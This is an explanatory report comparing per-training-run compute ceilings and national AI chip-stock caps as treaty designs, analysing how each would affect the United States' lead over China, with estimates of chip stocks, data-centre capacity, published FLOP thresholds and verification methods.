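# Limits on single AI training runs and caps on national chip stocks: which favours the United States and which favours China

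## Training runs, chip stocks and the gap between the United States and China

An international agreement to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, would probably limit computing power, or compute. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments can count these chips, unlike ideas or copies of software. The United States and China together hold about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, so most discussion of an agreement centres on these two countries.

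Such an agreement could set either a per-run ceiling or a national stock cap. A per-run ceiling limits the total computation of any single training run. The limit is the same for every country, and it constrains a company that wants to build a larger model, however many chips its country has. A national stock cap limits the total AI chip capacity that a country may hold, whatever it means to do with the chips. The United States leads China about sevenfold in chips, but its models are only months ahead, so the two designs would restrict the two countries differently.

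### Measuring a training run

A training run is the computation that produces one AI model. The developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters, feeds it text and other data, and corrects the parameters slightly after each batch. The corrections consist of additions and multiplications, and one of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a run is its total FLOP, which depends on four things:

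total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second and duration in seconds. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It stays well below one because chips often wait for data and for each other.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to fill in every term. The main part of the run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 54 days. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The model used 37 billion parameters to process each of 14.8 trillion fragments of text. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 17% of the 8-bit peak. With twice as many chips, DeepSeek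 could have finished in roughly half the time, but the run would have used the same number of operations. Proposals for a per-run ceiling set their thresholds in FLOP so that a developer cannot get under the limit by using fewer chips for longer.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

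The unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for running models after training. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. The chip counts are also uncertain because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

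### National chip stocks

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100e. In May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) gave a total of around 20 million. Dividing the total between countries requires deciding what makes a chip American or Chinese, and the published figures are based on different definitions.

The most recent figures, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, count compute by location. Customs records and estimates of domestic production show that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Customs records are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the chips cross a border on their way to a data centre. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data,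 adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share was 18% by number of chips but 10% by compute, so the average chip in China is little more than half as fast as the world average. An older Epoch AI count, also by location, covered large chip clusters in May 2025 and gave the United States about three-quarters of the total and China 15%.

Counts by owner assign chips to the buyer instead. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is close to the 72% by location, but partly by coincidence, because the five companies have data centres abroad and other American companies also own chips.

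Counting chips by location or by owner doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's use of foreign cloud services at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A count by location assigns those chips to the country where they are installed, and a count by owner assigns them to the cloud company, so a stock cap would need a separate rule for rented chips.

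Smuggling adds the largest uncertainty to the Chinese figure. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China, which implies a national stock of about 2 million H100e. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is about right, China's stock is between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100e, or 9% to 17% of Stanford's world total. The ownership database excludes smuggled chips.

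Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, which agrees with the customs figures. If smuggling were at the upper end of its range, the ratio would be nearer four or five.

Chip stocks are growing quickly everywhere. Stanford puts growth in world computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. At such rates, the last two years of sales make up most of the stock, so the date from which an agreement counted chips would matter a great deal.

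China's own production is small by comparison. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI's longer analysis puts Huawei's output below 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Without an agreement, and without more imports or smuggling, the American lead in chips would therefore widen.

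### The largest runs

Outsiders know less about the largest training run each country has carried out than about its chip stock. The leading American laboratories do not usually publish the FLOP used to train their models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 150 times as much as DeepSeek V3. That ratio is a poor measure of the gap between the two countries, because Grok 4 came out seven months after DeepSeek V3, which was an unusually efficient run and may not have been China's largest even then. Both figures are also old, and the largest runs of late 2026 are probably much bigger.

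The size of the largest data centres gives a more current guide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers could draw. They then inferred from Huawei's sales over time which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 older 910B chips, for a total of 81,000 H100e (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

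Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but probably not the largest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists another site in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100e, possibly owned and used by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each site, assuming a 100-day run at 20% of peak 8-bit speed.

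| Data centre | Capacity in late 2026 | Size of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 H100e | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 123,000 H100e | 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Colossus 2, United States | about 1.1 million H100e | 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

These examples illustrate what the sites could do, and no one is known to have done exactly these runs. Utilisation varies, a site rarely gives all its chips to one job, and a developer can join several sites for one run, which slows the run somewhat. China's national stock of about 2 million H100e is larger than that of Colossus 2, but China lacks a comparable concentration of fast chips in one place.

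On this measure China is about two years behind. Horinger reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had 80,000 in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* forecasts that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The VNET site may reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, about a third of what Colossus 2 already has.

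### Why the lead in models is only months

Wang estimates that American laboratories lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months in model quality. Other observers would give slightly different numbers, but this lead is far shorter than the two-year gap between the two countries' largest data centres.

Part of the explanation is that no country puts its whole chip stock into one model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the top laboratories. The large American cloud companies rent chips to thousands of customers and use others to choose advertisements and rank posts. Several competing laboratories share what remains for frontier AI, and they divide it between training, research and serving users. A sevenfold national lead in chips can therefore leave the best-equipped American laboratory with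 a much smaller lead over the best-equipped Chinese one. China also has enough chips for very large runs. At the utilisation assumed above, Horinger alone could repeat a run the size of Grok 4 in about six months.

Methods also spread faster than chips. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for fewer FLOP, lets a follower reach the leader's earlier level with a smaller run. Researchers publish many of these improvements or take them to new employers. In an example from within the United States, the *AI Index* reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to better selection and cleaning of the training data. The example shows that good methods can replace some compute, but not how much, because several benchmarks do not measure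 all of a model's abilities.

Chinese laboratories have also had more direct help. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of the best American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, gives a company some of the results of an expensive run that it did not pay for. In November 2026 the American government and laboratories moved to block all three. Parekh expects the American lead of three to six months to grow to nine.

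The gap in models may not stay so much smaller than the gap in chips. If Chinese laboratories have kept up mainly by using American chips and the outputs of American models, the new restrictions should slow them, and Huawei's small share of world production leaves them few alternatives. If they have kept up mainly through their own methods, a shortage of chips will hurt them less in building models than in serving them to many users. Which explanation is right helps determine how quickly China would reach a training-run limit at which the United States had already stopped, and how much a permanent disadvantage in chips would hurt it under a stock cap.

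### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit on compute, either for single training runs or for national chip stocks, and neither design is close to becoming a treaty. In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories want an international framework because no single laboratory is in a position to stop alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The two governments have moved more slowly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start a dialogue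 on AI (Washington Examiner, 2026, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). At first only China announced it, and without a date (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). The dialogue opened at the Trump-Xi summit in September, and a further meeting followed in Shenzhen in November.

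## How a ceiling on single training runs works and whom it stops first

A per-run ceiling is the same for every country, but it affects countries at different times, depending on how large their training runs already are. The United States currently has the largest run, with China behind it. The ceiling's effect on the American lead depends on whether it is set above both countries' largest runs so far, between them, or below both.

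### Above, between or below the largest runs

The following figures are illustrative. K is 10²⁷ FLOP, L is 5 × 10²⁶, F is 5 × 10²⁵, and the largest run in each country grows fourfold a year. The time a country has before it reaches the ceiling is

time in years = log(K ÷ largest run so far) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The leader needs to double its largest run to reach the ceiling, which takes 0.5 years. The follower needs a twentyfold increase, which takes about 2.2 years. For the 1.7 years in between, the leader's runs stay at the ceiling while the follower's continue to grow. After that, the two countries can train equally large models, and the leader no longer has its tenfold advantage in run size.

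A higher ceiling would only postpone this. The lost lead is log(L ÷ F) ÷ log(yearly growth), which does not depend on the ceiling, K. With K at 10²⁸, the leader could grow for 2.2 years instead of 0.5, but the follower would still catch up 1.7 years later.

A ceiling of 10²⁶ falls between the two countries' largest runs. The leader cannot train another model as large as its best one, but the follower can still double its largest run, which would take it half a year. A ceiling of 10²⁵ is below both countries' largest runs, so it immediately stops both from training models as large as their best. If the agreement lets them keep their existing models, the tenfold gap between those models remains.

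| Illustrative ceiling | Leader | Follower | Leader's remaining advantage in run size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | reaches it after 0.5 years | reaches it after 2.2 years | none |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | stops at once | reaches it after 0.5 years | fivefold, in existing models only |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | stops at once | stops at once | tenfold, in existing models only |

The timing depends heavily on growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At fivefold growth, the lost lead shrinks from 1.7 to 1.4 years. But the follower's compute may grow more slowly than the leader's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If the follower's largest run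 only doubled each year, the follower would need 4.3 years to reach 10²⁷.

China already has the hardware for a run of that size. At 20% of peak 8-bit speed, the VNET data centre in Inner Mongolia could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months, and Huawei's Horinger site could do so in about a year. The owner would have to dedicate every chip to the run for that whole time, which would be expensive but possible.

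A lead in run size also differs from a lead in capability, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average since 2023. The largest run does not always produce the best model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The first American company to reach a ceiling might therefore not have the best model, and the follower might match the leader's capability before matching its run size.

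### The proposed ceilings

Published proposals set ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. They limit compute rather than capability because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes one of the lowest limits. The draft treaty in its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars and uses less compute than DeepSeek V3's training run did.

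MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these thresholds. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, and MIRI compares governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead. The limit also allows for improvements in training methods during the one or two years before a treaty could take effect. Hobbyists would not cross the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP by accident, because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it. Models trained with that much computation have so far seemed harmless.

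In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) give 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling. They argue for compute limits in general rather than for this figure. They think testing finished models is too weak a safeguard because no one can test for dangers that no one has thought of.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposes a limit of 10²⁷ floating-point operations per training run in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He chose a figure above any run carried out by then, and he expects governments to adjust it. The limit is meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that a limit this high probably wouldn't prevent AI general and powerful enough to disrupt society, which he would control through liability and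 safety regulation.

Andrea Miotti has proposed ceilings at both extremes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the ceiling at 10²⁴ and required safeguards from 10²¹. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan meant to hold for at least 20 years, sets the ceiling at 10²⁷ and requires licences from 10²⁵. The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals.

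Placing these ceilings requires current values for L and F, but the public estimates are old. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is still the largest run in Epoch AI's records. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, they passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025 and reached about 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026.

The largest Chinese run on a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 is GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The list puts ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10²⁵. The GLM-4-Plus figure was inferred from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of about two on average. Chinese runs have probably grown a good deal since then. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 and which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. The parameter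 count is not enough to work out the FLOP, because models of this kind use only some of their parameters at a time. If China's largest run has grown fourfold a year since GLM-4-Plus came out in August 2024, it would reach about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026. If the same growth is counted from mid-2025, when GLM-4-Plus was still the largest on the list, the result is about 2.5 × 10²⁶. Horinger could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶, a middle value, in about half a year.

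| Proposal | Ceiling | Monitoring or other rules from | Position in mid-2025 | Probable position now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | below both countries' runs | below both |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | below both | below both |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | not specified | below both | below both |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | above both | between them |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | above both | between them |

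Whether a ceiling binds the leader first therefore depends on its level. The 10²⁷ proposals would bind the United States first. In 2025 it would have had some months of growth left under them, but today it would probably have to stop at once, while China could still roughly double its largest run. At 10²⁴ or 10²⁵, both countries would have to stop on the same day.

The United States would lose more than China if both stopped together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American developers would give up the larger models that their chips would otherwise let them build, and every new model in either country would be subject to the same limit. But pausing alone would be worse for the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would then catch up in about six months.

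The rules for existing models can matter as much as the ceiling. MIRI would let people keep using models built before the agreement, so the United States would keep benefiting from its best ones for a time. Miotti's 2023 treaty prohibits even possessing systems above the ceiling, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were already above 10²⁴. The rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* prohibit deploying any model above 10²⁷. When Aguirre wrote them, no developer would have had to withdraw a model. If American developers have since passed 10²⁷, they would have to withdraw their largest models, while Chinese developers probably would not.

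### What counts as one run

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, a new network learns general patterns from a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer adapts it to particular uses, for example by rewarding correct answers to math problems. Post-training may continue for many months, and the developer may also use the model to write training data for other models. If inspectors applied the ceiling to each stage separately, developers could use much more computation on the finished model than the ceiling allowed.

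Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters through a learning or search method, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They treat all further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, which is subject to the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Developers have published the parameters of many large models, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications.

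A post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is 0.02% of the original training run for a model the size of Grok 4. A limit this low comes close to freezing the leader's best models. Under a looser limit, American developers could keep improving their large older models, while Chinese developers would have smaller ones to start from.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre counts all the computation that contributed to a model. A base model trained with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10²⁶ has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁷, which exceeds his ceiling although neither stage does alone. A distilled model's total includes the computation used to train the larger model whose outputs it learned from.

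The distillation rule would mainly affect the follower. Suppose a Chinese company used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of an American model that had taken 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The small model's training would count as more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, making the model illegal. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to show where the training data came from and know the size of the American run, which developers usually keep secret.

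Aguirre does not count trial models that developers train and then discard, which leaves out much of the computation behind a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024, and experiments were among the main uses of the rest. A country with more chips could therefore still run more experiments under the same ceiling.

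The rules also have to specify the number format. Chips can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so if inspectors converted everything to 16-bit, a developer could halve the official size of a run by training in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations. Miotti's 2023 treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Taken literally, that would exclude most of the DeepSeek V3 run, which mainly used the 8-bit format.

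### Limits on cluster speed

Some proposals also limit the speed of a cluster of connected chips, in FLOP per second. This is an intermediate form between a per-run ceiling and a national stock cap. Inspectors can check it by examining the hardware, as they would for a stock cap, but a country may have as many separate clusters as it likes. A speed limit restricts run size indirectly:

largest run = cluster speed × utilisation × longest practical duration

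Epoch AI estimates that the longest practical training run lasts about nine months, or 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds. A developer whose run would take longer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods.

*A Narrow Path* limits computing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and requires licences from 10¹⁷, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. If the limit applies to clusters, it is much stricter than the plan's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a cluster of that speed running at 20% utilisation could complete only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months. The limit corresponds to about 5,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed. Horinger is 16 times larger and Colossus 2 more than 200 times larger, so operators in both countries would have to divide their largest sites.

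Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a cluster figure of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, but it would do little to support their example ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, because a cluster of that speed would pass the ceiling in six days at 20% utilisation. Aguirre also uses 10²⁰, but as a limit on how fast a finished AI system may run. His threshold for hardware is lower, at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and a connected cluster above it would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to continue computing.

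Speed limits work only if developers cannot easily train one model across several clusters. Training has traditionally required very fast links between chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research in which Google DeepMind researchers got similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and conclude that limits on cluster size may soon lose much of their effect.

### Why a fixed ceiling becomes looser

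A ceiling fixed in FLOP permits more capable models every year because algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster decline. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods, and after a little over four years it would match one of 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary compute about sevenfold.

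The same process would erode a lead that a low ceiling had at first preserved. Suppose an American model from before the agreement used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training efficiency tripled each year, a developer in any country could match that model with a permitted run after 5.7 years under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, or after 3.6 years under a ceiling of 10²⁵. Partly for this reason, MIRI's draft also restricts research on training methods. If those restrictions worked, the older American models would keep their advantage for longer.

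Governments could also keep lowering the ceiling. To offset threefold annual progress, they would have to cut it by two-thirds each year, which would lower a ceiling of 10²⁷ to about 4 × 10²⁵ in three years. That is probably below China's largest run today, so a ceiling that at first stopped only the United States would eventually stop both countries.

Miotti calls for a review at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts who would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. In MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either government could keep the ceiling loose by refusing.

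### What inspectors need to know

To check a ceiling, inspectors must find out whether each large job is training a model or only running one, how many operations it uses, and whether it continues earlier training. Network traffic helps them tell training from running a model, because training usually needs much faster connections. Inspectors could therefore limit a site to running models by having the operator install slow cables.

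Cloud companies already record the hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use of each job, but not the customer's code or data, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). The paper concludes that a regulator with these records from all the large providers could probably detect runs that developers had split up to stay under a threshold.

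MIRI's draft would require far more. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must hand over all the training code, give supervised access to all the data and estimate the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and they check that it uses only methods from an approved list. They may also rerun parts of a declared job to see whether the results match. If no verification method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

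An earlier version of the article, If Anyone Builds It's *AI Training*, counted 30 days of silence from the treaty's inspectorate as approval, unless the inspectorate asked for more time. The later text lets each government veto medium-sized runs in the other country and see how that country's companies train models. American companies probably have more to lose from this, because their methods are part of the lead that the ceiling already reduces.

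Special hardware could make inspection less intrusive. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a tamper-proof processor that would sit beside each AI chip and issue receipts for its computation. Inspectors could add up the receipts for a finished model without seeing the code. The processor needs several more years of research. A simpler system, in which a chip stops after a set number of operations unless it receives a new licence, could be ready within a year. However, a well-resourced government might be able to defeat it.

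These methods all apply to known sites, but a ceiling also requires inspectors to find unknown ones. A lower ceiling means they have to look for smaller sites. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each proposed limit at 20% of peak 8-bit speed.

| Hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
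| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually detect a site of 10,000 H100e by its cooling equipment, unless the owner has tried to hide it. A site of 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a site of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could ignore sites too small for a satellite to recognise, but they would have to worry about concealed sites of around 100,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of that size difficult to hide but cannot rule them out. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop both countries on the same day, but a single container could hold enough chips to break it within a year.

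## What the country with more chips can still do under a per-run ceiling

A per-run ceiling does not limit how many training runs a country can do. Once two countries have reached the ceiling, the one with more chips can still train more models and use more chips for research and for running finished models. Final training runs take only a small part of the leading laboratories' compute, so much of the American lead in chips would remain useful.

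### How many runs at once

Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP and a run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds. Each H100e performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 20% of its peak 8-bit speed.

chips per run = 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 320,000 H100e

A country with 20 million H100e could do about 62 such runs at once, and one with 2 million, which is close to China's estimated stock, could do about 6. About 14 million H100e were located in the United States at the end of 2025, enough for 45 runs, and the total there has probably passed 20 million since.

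The count somewhat favours China, because no known Chinese site has 320,000 H100e. A Chinese developer would have to link several sites or accept a longer run, while Colossus 2 alone has enough chips for three runs at once.

But no single laboratory controls a national stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, whether owned or rented, five American laboratories used at the end of 2025. The last column divides each estimate by 320,000.

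| Laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 | Ceiling-size runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 3.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 3.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million H100e | 1.9 |

Together the five could have done about 19 runs. The estimate for Google DeepMind is the least certain, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. OpenAI alone used almost as much compute as the 2 million H100e assumed for the smaller country.

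### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had published financial accounts before listing in Hong Kong. The rest of the spending went to experiments, training data written by models, and models that the companies never released.

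| Laboratory and period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI), mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. The estimates also depend on assumed chip prices and utilisation.

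Newer figures separate compute for research from compute for serving users but do not show the share used for final training runs. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Press reports used by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving users, or about 60 to 40.

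OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). It did not give the starting share, so the current one could still be small.

A training run at a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would use little of this capacity. If OpenAI used half the compute it had at the end of 2025 for research for a year, it could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. One run at the ceiling would use 9% of that, about the same share as its final training runs used in 2024.

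The ceiling does not restrict the compute that serves users, which is one reason the United States would lose less than one might expect from the limit on model size. American companies could keep selling access to their models and spend the income on more chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The think tank IFP proposes moving compute from the riskiest AI research to deployment and safety work as a way to slow AI development.

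### More models, more data and longer reasoning

The simplest use of the surplus is to train many models at the ceiling. A developer could make separate models for programming, biology and other fields, or train several candidates and keep the best. The returns would fall quickly, because models of the same size trained by similar methods tend to have similar abilities. But the country with more chips could absorb more failures. A failed run at the ceiling would tie up a sixth of the smaller country's chips for three months, but less than a sixtieth of the larger country's. Today the incentives to take risks are partly reversed. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories with little compute are more willing to try risky methods, because a failure at the largest scale costs so much.

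The country with more chips could also use its surplus to generate training data. A model works through a large number of problems at length, the developer keeps the good solutions, and a new model of the same size is trained on them. The new model can then generate better data for the next one. Generating the data does not adjust any parameters, so it would probably not count towards the ceiling under Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run.

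The country with fewer chips would have enough for this too. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each fragment of text. Using a model like DeepSeek V3, the chips for one ceiling-size run could generate in 90 days about 90 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train V3, even at a tenth of the efficiency assumed above. More chips would still help a developer who wanted longer solutions and discarded most of them. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that the cost of running one standard set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such data cheaper for both countries. It is not publicly known whether laboratories already repeat the cycle from one model to the next.

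Finally, a developer can let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute per answer to perform equally well. By that estimate, a country that used ten times as much compute on each answer would gain about as much as it would from a training run five times as large. The estimate is rough. In one of Ruiloba Portilla's examples, a set of difficult science questions, the model with less training needed only 14 times as many fragments of text to reach the same score.

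Longer reasoning stops helping after a point, and that point depends partly on training. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every length of reasoning. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional fragment of reasoning, although the smaller model gained more on another test. Under a ceiling, both countries could let their best model reason to its useful limit on a few important problems, but the country with ten times the chips could do so on ten times as many problems.

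### Does research compute produce better methods?

Experiments may be the most valuable use of the surplus, since a better method makes every run at the ceiling more capable. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls. But Epoch AI also points out that many of the most important recent methods, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have a great deal of compute. Compute may not be the only reason, since those companies also pay very well. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

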